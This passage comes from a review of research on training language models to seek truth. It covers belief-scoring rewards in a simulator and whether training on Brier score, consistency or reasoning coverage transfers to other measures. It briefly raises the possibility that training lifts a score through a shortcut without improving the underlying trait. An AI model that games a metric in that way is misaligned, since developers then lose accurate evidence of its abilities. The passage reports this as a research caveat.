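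If the correct belief is known, a trainer can instead reward a model for matching it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains agents in a simulator that can calculate exactly what they should believe after each observation. The agent writes down its belief before every action, and the reward includes a heavy penalty for answering before it has enough evidence. A variant also scores the written belief against the exact one. A model that never updated would do badly under this variant. However, nobody can calculate the correct belief about most real questions, let alone value questions.

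### Whether training on one score improves another

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* trained models on one measure and tested them on others. In about half of these tests, the training either didn't help or did harm. None of these set-ups improved forecasting accuracy, but training directly on the Brier score did.

Training on one measure significantly improved another in only two cases, each within a single domain. On forecasting questions, training for accuracy made answers more consistent. On conceptual questions, training for consistency improved the model's ability to clear up confused concepts, as rated by a judge model.

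Improving accuracy also made answers more consistent, but greater consistency did not improve forecasting accuracy, as logic would suggest, since consistent answers can still be wrong. Training on outcomes does not reliably improve consistency either. In Chandak and colleagues' experiment, it made results on the negation check worse.

If all these scores measured one underlying trait, such as a general tendency to seek the truth, training that strengthened the trait should raise them all. The cross-tests are evidence against a single trait, but they don't settle the question. Training may have raised one score through a shortcut that left the trait unchanged, and then the others wouldn't move even if they all measured that trait. The study is also preliminary, by its own description. Whether or not the scores share a trait, a higher score on one after training is weak evidence of improvement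 on another, so developers need to test separately for whatever they care about.

One reward, for reasoning coverage, did seem to have broader benefits. Reasoning coverage is the share of the considerations in a human-written answer that the model also mentions. The model loses nothing for adding its own considerations or reaching a different conclusion. The study reports very large improvements on other measures and in other domains, which fits poorly with its statement that only two pairs transferred. It attributes the gains to much longer reasoning, and notes that the model got better at thinking of considerations but not obviously better at judging them. The benefit may therefore come from more thorough work rather than from a shared trait.

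Training a model for reasoning coverage and then on the Brier score worked poorly, although in theory it should produce a model that thinks of more considerations and weighs them better. The study recommends choosing one reward or the other according to what the model is for.
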